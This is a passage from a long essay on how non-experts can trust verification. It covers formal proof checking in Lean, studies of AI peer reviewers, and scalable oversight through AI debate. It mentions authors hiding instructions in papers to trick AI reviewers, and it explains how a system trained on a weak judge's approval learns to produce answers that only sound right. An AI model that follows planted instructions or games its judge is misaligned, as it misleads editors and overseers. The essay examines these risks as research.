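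The weights are also less precise than they look, because they depend partly on luck. Two perfectly calibrated experts could easily score 0.9 and 0.1 on the same 20 questions, and one would then count nine times as much as the other if their answers were equally informative. The seed questions also have to resemble the real one. If the analyst asks about drug clearance in adults because those answers are easy to find, an expert who wrongly treats infants as small adults could get a perfect score and most of the weight.

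## Who can vouch for a proof that no referee can check?

Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues warn in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that some proofs now stretch the limits of what people can comprehend. Even the best specialists may be unable to tell an editor whether such a proof is right. This can happen even though mathematics ought to be the easiest field in which to rely on referees, since a proof is either valid or not and all the evidence is on the page.

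### Ninety-nine percent certain

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, after doing part of the work with his student Samuel Ferguson. He had reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 cases and used computers to rule them out. Buzzard, in *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, mentions 23,000 separate checks in one part of the proof.

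Hales submitted some 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of programs and data to the *Annals of Mathematics*. The journal appointed a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof a year later.

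Few papers get a 99 percent endorsement from twelve specialists. But the referees could not say where the remaining 1 percent of doubt lay, and a bug in a single program might have invalidated the proof.

Hales had already started a project to remove the doubt. He and 21 collaborators rewrote the proof for two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle, which test every step of a proof written in a formal language. He had thought this might take 20 years, but they finished in 2014, after 11 years, and published the result in 2017. Hales also reorganised the argument and listed corrections to the original. The formal proof therefore established that Kepler was right, but not that every page the referees had read was correct.

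### A published proof that few accept

The Kepler referees were tired, but they found nothing wrong with the argument. Specialists are far more divided over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. If you multiply together the different primes that divide a, b or c, the product is usually larger than c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. According to the conjecture, for any ε above zero, only finitely many such sums have

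c > (product of the primes)^(1 + ε)

In 2012 Mochizuki, who works at Kyoto University, posted four papers totalling more than 500 pages. The papers relied on a theory he had built largely alone, and few people could follow it. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with him. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper had a gap that small changes could not repair. Mochizuki answered that they had treated several copies of the same objects as identical, when his theory depends on keeping the copies apart. Scholze and Stix thought this simplification was harmless and could not see what the extra copies achieved.

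A journal run by Mochizuki's institute published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. The mathematician Kirti Joshi later claimed to have closed the gap, but neither Mochizuki nor Scholze accepted his argument. At the end of 2025, most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle still regarded the conjecture as unproved.

A layperson could not settle the dispute over Mochizuki's proof by comparing credentials, since both sides have excellent ones, and trusting peer review would lead them to the side that most specialists reject. A better clue is that Mochizuki's supporters have had years to explain Corollary 3.12 and have persuaded few specialists outside their group. The supporters reply that the critics have not studied the theory for long enough, but a layperson cannot check that either.

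Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Scholze soon afterwards finished a proof of his own that was so convoluted he was not certain it was correct. He asked Buzzard whether volunteers could translate it into Lean, now the most widely used proof checker among mathematicians. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to referee the proof. About half a year later, the volunteers had confirmed the part that worried him. In 2025 Mochizuki also supported translating his theory into Lean. If Corollary 3.12 follows from what comes before it, Lean would accept a correct formal proof of it, whatever anyone thought of Mochizuki.

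### What a proof checker leaves to trust

Lean's checking is done by its kernel, a small piece of code that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The steps are tiny. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, so if S(n) is the number after n, then 2 is S(S(0)). It defines addition by two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel applies the second rule twice and then the first:

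2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

A hard theorem may need many millions of steps, but each one is about as simple as these. The kernel would reject any step that did not follow, even if a careless student or a dishonest AI system had written the proof. Readers therefore do not have to trust the author, but they still have to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

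The kernel could have bugs, and Lean has had some. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A presentation from Lean (2026) adds that disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would have caught alone. Editors want independent referees for the same reason, and the approach has the same limit in both cases. If every programmer followed the same mistaken description of the rules, all the kernels would agree on a wrong answer.

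Axioms are easier to inspect. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three standard ones that Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, relies on. An author can add others, even the theorem itself, but a single command shows which axioms a proof uses. Authors can also write "sorry" in place of a step they plan to fill in later, so anyone checking a finished proof has to make sure that no "sorry" remains.

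No command can tell you whether the definitions and the statement mean what the author intended. A person has to read them.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Suppose a hospital wants proof that its software never prescribes more than the maximum dose. A programmer defines the safety margin as the maximum minus the dose, in whole milligrams, and asks an AI system to prove that the margin is never below zero. Lean accepts this:

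`theorem margin_ok (maximum dose : ℕ) : maximum - dose ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _`

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean. Subtraction therefore stops at 0, so 5 − 8 equals 0. The theorem holds even when the maximum is 5 milligrams and the dose is 8. It is true and correctly proved, but it does not guarantee safety. The programmer should have asked for a proof that the dose is at most the maximum. Lean would have rejected every attempt, since nothing in the theorem limits the dose.

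Such slips can also make a hard problem trivial. Fermat's last theorem implies that x³ + y³ = z³ has no solution in positive whole numbers. If someone writes ℕ and forgets to exclude 0, an AI system can "refute" the theorem at once with 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could show whether the equations allow a smooth flow to "blow up", with the fluid becoming infinitely fast at some point. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found a flow that blows up. It released a 166-page paper and a Lean version of the proof.

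NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes several mathematicians who found the paper almost unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans" and complained that it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. Yet few of them doubted the result. Gómez-Serrano said there seemed to be a consensus that it was correct, because the Lean code had compiled as expected.

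Until recently, nobody could have checked such a paper in Lean so quickly. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from an old estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours. OpenAI took 17 hours. The saving is enormous, though smaller than these figures suggest, because Cook compares one person's working hours with the elapsed time for a company running a great deal of computing at once.

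The official Navier-Stokes problem, which Charles Fefferman worded in 2000, allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's flow needs one. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts had in mind the narrower problem without a force. The mismatch came from the official wording, not from a mistranslation of it. Soon after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

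In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raised a different objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found that they do not match. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses m + 5, which gives a weaker result. The paper and the code also use different arguments to bound a term involving pressure, and the resulting bounds differ.

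They give a simpler example of this. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that the code had compiled might have concluded that the original proof was correct. An AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts its proof need not preserve the mistakes, or even the method, of the original.

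Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary refereeing. That seems right, especially for anyone who wants to use one of its lemmas in other work. They go too far in suggesting that a successful translation may give no confidence in the written argument. If a formal proof succeeds with closely related lemmas, the written proof is more likely to be repairable, as Hales's was. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve, but that result concerns the worst case and does not show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

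### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said a written version would be unreadable because the machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

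The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, endorsed by the organisation that develops Lean, expressing "full confidence" in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the English text. The checkers used four criteria from a blog post dated 12 November, eight days before the release.

| Criterion | What the communities reported |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version |
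| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools matched the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

People can do the first of these checks by reading. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is roughly this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

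A number theorist can compare that line with a textbook in a minute, although she must also check how Mathlib defines ζ. Loeffler and Stoll described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well over a year before Alpöge's announcement, so he could not have worded it to suit his proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 files compiled and passed through Lean's kernel, and the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the log for 22 November still listed a re-check of the complete export by Lean's own kernel as unfinished. This seems slightly inconsistent with the joint statement, which includes Lean's kernel among the checkers that had already accepted the export, but other people may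 have completed that run first. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also credits Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo with repeating the checks, but unwire.hk mentions only a draft he wrote to explain the mathematics.

The verified theorems include a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider classes that mathematicians care about. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize.

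*Understanding AI* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. The programs could share a bug, but two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. A very small doubt remains about shared mistakes and about the definitions.

Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told the *New York Times*, while confirmation was still pending, that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result. The Kepler referees gave nearly the same figure after four years of reading. Outsiders had little choice but to take the referees' word about the remaining doubt. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks on Alpöge's proof without knowing number theory. That includes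 OpenAI, which would have good reason to publicise a rival's mistake.

Conventional checking is still slow. Mathematicians are working through a separate 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had been showing to colleagues for months.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Alpöge does not fully understand his own proof. In his note he admitted that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", and said the Lean code should settle any doubt. So the Riemann hypothesis appears to be a theorem that nobody can yet explain, though many people have good reason to believe it. The chain of trust ends with a file that no one has read and several programs that have checked it, whereas Hardwig thought such a chain must end with somebody who has the evidence.

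That is not enough for mathematicians. Maynard said the point of the Navier–Stokes problem was "the human understanding behind it". Mathematicians want methods they can use on other problems, and a true statement with an unreadable proof gives them few. *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post on OpenAI's announcement, asks anyone who publishes an AI-generated proof to also explain in detail how they got it, so others can learn from the method. Formal checking can also help with understanding. Scholze said that the work of checking his proof had shown him what made it succeed.

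A decision-maker can often do without an explanation. One well-known primality test always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions and the tester tries every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number n. An engineer who relies on this test needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but not why. She also needs to know exactly which version has been proved, and in this case it is the one the test requires.

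Lean would also help the editor with the dosing formula, although most of what she publishes could not be formalised. If the authors formalised their eleven pages, she would know the derivation was valid without asking a referee. They would also have to state the assumption about kidney clearance as a condition of the theorem, where the hospital committee could see it. Lean could not check whether infants meet that condition, so she would still need the kidney specialist. If he found that infants clear the drug 20 percent more slowly than the authors assumed, the theorem would not apply to them, and someone who understood the derivation would have to work out how much the doses should change.

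## Can AI systems do the reviewing?

An editor who cannot find a kidney specialist might ask an AI system to review the dosing paper instead. She may also get an AI review without asking for one, if a referee gives the manuscript to a chatbot and submits its answer as his own.

### Undeclared reviews at ICLR

In 2025 some authors at ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose scores Huang modelled, suspected that AI had written their reviews. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025) reports that Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University was one of several researchers who found their reviews oddly wordy and full of requests for unusual statistics. He offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference's reviews for AI-generated text. Pangram, which makes a tool for detecting such text, scanned them and classed 15,899, or 21 percent, as fully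 AI-generated. It found signs of AI use in more than half.

The detector probably made few false accusations. Pangram ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and it labeled none of them fully AI-generated. NeurIPS cites audits that put the detector's false positive rate below 0.1 percent. Even if people had written all 75,800 reviews, that rate would produce fewer than 76 false accusations. Pangram was testing its own detector on the 2022 reviews, though, and reviewers may write differently now.

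The label is harder to interpret. NeurIPS used the same detector on submitted papers, and warns that a score of 100 percent means substantial AI use in many parts of the text, not that AI wrote all of it. A detector also cannot show whether the referee or the AI judged the paper. A referee who studied the paper and gave a chatbot his rough notes might get the same label as one who never read it.

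ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Its retrospective on the 2026 conference describes how the organisers checked 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people. They ran two detectors and alerted an area chair only when both classed a review as entirely AI-generated. The chair then considered the alert alongside other signs of a poor review. The organisers did not publish how many reviews both detectors flagged, so their account can't be used to check Pangram's figure.

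Undeclared AI reviews can mislead an editor even when they are good. If both referees of the dosing paper used the same chatbot, she would think she had two independent opinions when she had something closer to one.

### A labelled AI review for every paper

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence used AI reviews openly. Its 2026 meeting received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation.

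The AI system went through each paper five times, looking at its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web. It then drafted a review, criticised it and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. OpenAI covered the cost with free credits.

The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors (by 0.67) and raising points the respondent had not considered (by 0.61). Respondents also thought AI reviews gave more space to minor issues and contained more technical errors. 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not.

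Few of the people involved answered. Of 5,834 responses, 2,009 concerned AI reviews, and only 575 of those came from authors. Even if each of the 575 was about a different paper, they would cover just 2.5 percent of the papers. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people chose whether to respond. There are two more reasons to discount the ratings. Readers in the NeurIPS padding experiment gave higher marks to longer reviews, and AAAI respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long. Authors also give lower marks to reviews that recommend rejection, and the AI reviews never recommended it. Committee members, who had less reason to resent a review, preferred the AI reviews by smaller margins.

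The committee's other answers suggest that the AI reviews worked best as an addition to human reviews. About 47 percent said the AI review had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

Some respondents valued an AI review as protection against malicious behaviour by people. In ICLR's 2026 round, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed, and the organisers reset the scores and assigned new area chairs. Nobody can threaten an AI reviewer, although an author can try to trick one by hiding instructions in the paper.

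### What AI reviewers catch

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test whether AI systems would find them, since opinions about a review do not show whether it found the paper's mistakes. The systems found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

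The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, found 30. Medical referees found about a third of the errors in the *BMJ* tests, but the papers and errors were different. Litvak had also adjusted the difficulty until the systems no longer found everything, so the score of 71 partly reflects the difficulty he settled on. He mentions a similar test by Dang Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The best system in that test found 71.6 percent.

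Using several systems helped a lot. The eleven that Litvak lists together found 93 of the 100 errors, but all of them missed the other seven. If the systems had missed errors independently, and every error had been equally hard, the chance of even one error escaping all eleven would have been under 2 percent.

All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement about preregistration (publishing a plan of analysis before collecting the data) and their assurance that they had reported every measure they took. A careful referee would have asked whether the authors had measured other things and left them out, but none of the AI systems did.

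Earlier AI models had a similar weakness. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) removed important details of method from 508 papers and asked GPT-4o to score them. Its overall ratings fell by an average of 0.07 points on a ten-point scale, and its ratings for soundness did not change. Newer models are much better reviewers, but Litvak's seven errors suggest that they still have this weakness. They could easily miss the flaw in the dosing paper. If its authors never stated their assumption that infants clear the drug as adults do, a reviewer would have to notice the omission.

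Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the ones that matched no planted error were right. Some may have pointed to real flaws already in the papers. With its extra reasoning switched off, the same model made 704 comments and found only 66 of the planted errors. A system could score well on this test by objecting to almost everything, leaving an editor with some 50 to 70 comments per paper to sort through.

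An AI model also decided which comments matched which errors, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. He admits some unease about this. It is unclear how common each kind of planted error is in real papers.

The AAAI system did a little worse on its own test, finding 64 percent of 783 planted errors. A single request to the same kind of model found 43 percent, so splitting the work into stages helped. But some errors the system found did not reach the final review. Its fifth stage caught 82 of the 154 errors about a paper's significance, and only 69 of the 154 appeared in the review.

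### Forty-five scientists compare the reviews

To find out how often AI criticisms are right, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours checking them. Neubig, who had raised the alarm at ICLR, was a co-author. The team took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the original referees' reports, and had three AI systems review the version those referees had read. The scientists then judged whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, how much it mattered on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

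| Reviewer | Correct | Average importance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly important and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |

The AI systems made more mistakes than the best human referee, but the points they raised were more important. The difference in importance may be partly due to the instructions, which limited the AI systems to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average. A referee limited to five criticisms will leave out minor ones such as typing errors.

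The best human referees, however, made more good criticisms than GPT-5.2. Their criticisms received the top verdict on all three questions 544 times, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2, though both figures count a criticism twice if two scientists rated it. An author might reasonably prefer the longer human review, even with more trivial points in it. In a later test, the share of good criticisms did not fall when GPT-5.4 was allowed fifteen instead of five, so a higher limit might not hurt AI reviews much. But an AI system did the judging in that test.

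AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than human referees' did. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21 percent of pairs, and two humans in about 3 percent. Length explains some of the gap, because identical reviews match in a larger share of pairs when they contain fewer points. Two identical reviews with four points each match in 4 of 16 pairs, or 25 percent, while two with nine points each match in 9 of 81, or 11 percent. That accounts for roughly a factor of two, but the difference was sixfold.

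Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel seems to reduce the variety of criticisms only a little. A single AI reviewer raised 27 percent of a human referee's points, about the same as a second human did. No human referee raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and the scientists judged 82 percent of those correct. Replacing the whole panel with AI reviewers would reduce variety more, since three AI reviewers together raised only 46 percent of the human referees' points.

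The scientists' comments help explain the mistakes. The most common complaint was that AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to repeat the analysis, although experiments at CERN normally keep that material internal. AI reviewers also said that things were missing from papers when they were there. Claude Opus 4.5 said that one paper had not corrected a known bias in air-pollution models, although the paper described the correction over several lines. Together with Litvak's result, this suggests that an editor should be wary when an AI reviewer says that something is missing from a paper or that nothing is.

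AI reviewers did better at laborious checks. They compared the authors' computer code with the text, which one scientist admitted not doing regularly because it takes so long. On the dosing paper, an AI reviewer might find an error in the code that calculates the doses but still misjudge what paediatricians normally expect from such a formula.

### Relief for reviewers, or a target for authors?

Supporters of AI review point to the growing number of papers. Overloaded referees judge less carefully, which gives weak papers a better chance, so authors submit more of them and the load increases. AI systems could break this cycle by doing checks that people don't have time for.

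In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) accepts much of this. She thinks AI systems are well suited to what she calls integrity filtering, such as finding plagiarism, invented references or results that the authors' own code does not reproduce. ICLR already does some of this. For its 2026 conference, it searched automatically for invented references, had at least three people check every flagged paper, and rejected those whose invented references were confirmed.

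Hullman objects to epistemic filtering, in which a system judges how good the science is from signs it can detect. Commonly proposed signs include whether a result replicates, whether it survives changes to the analysis, and whether the authors preregistered their plan. She argues that none of these reliably separates good research from bad. A false result can replicate repeatedly if every replication shares the same flaw in measurement, and a real effect can fail to replicate because the studies were too small. Requiring preregistration also penalises exploratory work, in which researchers cannot plan every analysis in advance.

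Authors will also put more effort into whatever the system rewards and less into qualities it cannot detect. Suppose a journal's AI system gave extra credit to results that hold up under many variations. The dosing paper could earn a high mark by repeating its calculations on twenty sets of adult data and getting nearly the same formula every time, even though this would make the formula no safer for infants.

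An author with access to the AI reviewer a journal uses could run fifty versions of a paper through it and keep the one it rates highest. Authors can't do this with their future human referees, although those referees have crude standards too and authors already write to please them. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this, in which one model, trained to imitate human reviewers' scores, rewards another for writing papers that it rates highly. Human referees also differ in what they reward, so a paper written to suit one may annoy the next, whereas a single AI system used everywhere would apply the same mistaken standard to every paper.

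Baumann and colleagues (2026) want a moratorium on AI-generated reviews until somebody shows that authors cannot manipulate them. They found that AI reviews of ICLR papers were less varied than human ones, and that authors could get better reviews by having AI rewrite their papers. Hullman replies that no reviewer could pass such a test, because no short list of stable signs captures scientific quality. She would instead require developers to say what each sign is supposed to reveal, which decision it should affect and how authors might exploit it. She illustrates the need for this with psychology studies, where knowing whether a result was statistically significant, or had replicated, helped to identify studies with a strong signal relative to noise but did not help to tell whether a reported effect was in the right direction.

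Hullman's argument is stronger, since a ban on anything authors can manipulate would also rule out human referees. But her requirement would be hard to enforce. A busy editor who sees "low robustness" beside a paper's title may treat it as a verdict, whatever the documentation says. Hullman herself warns that human oversight is not a sufficient safeguard, because people rely too much on flags they have no time to check.

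### Who checks the AI reviewer?

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, and the editor cannot tell which ones. She could send them all to the authors for a response, as she would with a human referee's objections. But the authors have an interest in dismissing good criticisms, and answering fifty comments takes them a long time.

Specialists do not always agree either. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two scientists judging the same criticism agreed 86 percent of the time on whether it was correct and 60 percent of the time on how important it was. Chance alone would have produced most of the agreement on correctness, and kappa, which adjusts for chance, was only 0.28.

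A second AI system could do the checking more cheaply. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges agreed with scientists about as often as scientists agreed with one another, but that still leaves room for a consistent bias. In their automated benchmark, 89 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms counted as correct, important and well supported, compared with 60 percent when scientists did the judging. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53 and 50 percent. The two exercises used slightly different sets of papers, and the benchmark may have applied a looser standard of importance. Still, an editor choosing between the two systems would see GPT-5.2 ahead by 36 percentage points on the automated figures but by only 10 on the scientists'.

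AI systems can also make mistakes when they do the editor's job of summing up reviews. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, changing one reviewer's favourable recommendation to "strong reject" lowered GPT-4o's overall score for a paper by 1.65 points out of ten. When the researchers first asked for separate scores on each aspect of the paper, the same change had almost no effect. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result is a good reason to test the instructions as well as the model.

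*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and AI systems supervise each other, so that whoever writes a critique does not also decide how much it counts. In one half of the scheme, an AI system criticises the paper, and human supervisors judge the criticism and score the paper. In the other half, people write the criticism, and an AI system works out what score it supports and looks for weaknesses in it. An area chair sees the results of both halves and decides.

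They tried this with ChatGPT-5.1 on one paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025, after its four reviewers gave it very different scores.

| Who wrote the critique | Who scored the paper from it | Scores out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four ICLR reviewers | The same reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| Four ICLR reviewers | ChatGPT | 6, 8, 6, 8 |
| ChatGPT | Four human supervisors | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 8 |

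The last row supports separating the two jobs. ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 based on its own critique, in which it found no faults. All four human reviewers gave the paper a lower score, and ChatGPT found faults in all of their reviews. Wang and colleagues treat the reviewer who gave a 3 as a useful example, because ChatGPT gave the paper a 6 based on his written criticisms. He may have been too harsh, or ChatGPT may be lenient, since it never scored the paper lower than a human reviewer had.

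All four supervisors found their task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought their work improved. The scheme replaces four full reviews with two full reviews and two checks, so it saves labour if checking a critique takes less time than writing a review. But the task may have felt easier partly because two supervisors never looked at the paper. All four also read the same critique, so their similar scores are weak evidence that they were right.

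Wang and colleagues accept that a test on one paper cannot show whether mutual supervision leads to better decisions. Nobody knows what the right decision on that paper was. A stronger test would use papers with planted errors and count how many got through with and without the scheme.

AI supervision of human reviews has already had a much larger trial. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised study of about 20,000 reviews, in which an AI system gave reviewers feedback on vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that such checking is practical at a large conference. Such feedback could prompt referees to explain objections they have already made, but it is less likely to help them think of ones they missed.

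People who supervise an AI reviewer face the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues ask supervisors to note anything important the AI's critique leaves out, which they can hardly do without reading the paper. If ChatGPT reviewed the dosing formula and did not mention infants' kidneys, a supervisor who read only its critique would probably not think of them.

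## Can a weaker judge get true answers from a stronger AI system?

If a supervisor approves an AI critique of the dosing paper without noticing that the critique leaves out infants' kidneys, one bad formula may get through. The damage spreads if a developer also uses her verdicts to train the system. A common training method rewards an AI system for answers that a judge approves, which makes similar answers more likely. A judge who cannot tell a sound answer from one that only sounds right will reward both, and the system will learn to produce whichever is easier.

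Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. A supervisor can sometimes judge work without being able to do it. For example, people who couldn't program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it lands one. Supervision becomes difficult when an answer can contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to see, even with the system's explanation.

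### Arguing down to one checkable fact

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed setting two equally capable AI systems against each other. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which one said the most useful true things. Training rewards each system for winning, so each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. In the original proposal both systems could choose the same answer, but most later experiments assign the debaters opposite sides.

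Suppose one system, Alice, says that the dosing formula is safe for infants. The other, Bob, replies that page six assumes infants clear the drug as adults do. Alice cites a study that supports the assumption. Bob says that the youngest child in that study was ten. The editor can now check the ages in the study without following the derivation or knowing anything about kidneys. Unlike Goldman's novice, who listens to a debate to work out which speaker knows more, the editor only has to settle the last point in dispute.

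The debate can be this short because it follows a single line of argument. Alice is expected to cite the best study she has, and she loses if she changes her argument halfway through. The result can therefore be no better than the debaters' choice of what to say.

The same method can settle questions that would take far too long to check in full. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six. Bob makes her split the claim in two, and she says there are four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. He challenges the second half, so she says there are two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. He challenges the first of these. She then has to claim that 9 or 10 is prime, and she picks 9. The judge knows that 9 is 3 × 3 and rules for Bob. Each step halves the range, so 40 steps would be enough for all the numbers up to a trillion.

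Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate in terms of computational complexity. A judge who checks one answer and its supporting evidence can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check. If Bob may reply once, the judge H can settle any question *q* of the form

there is an argument *x* such that, for every reply *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

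where 1 means that Alice wins. If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. This class contains every question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is a fast algorithm that applies its rules without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. For human judges, they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can confirm.

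In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might need an exponential number of computing steps to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents debates that an honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, so they lose much of the advantage of following a single line of argument.

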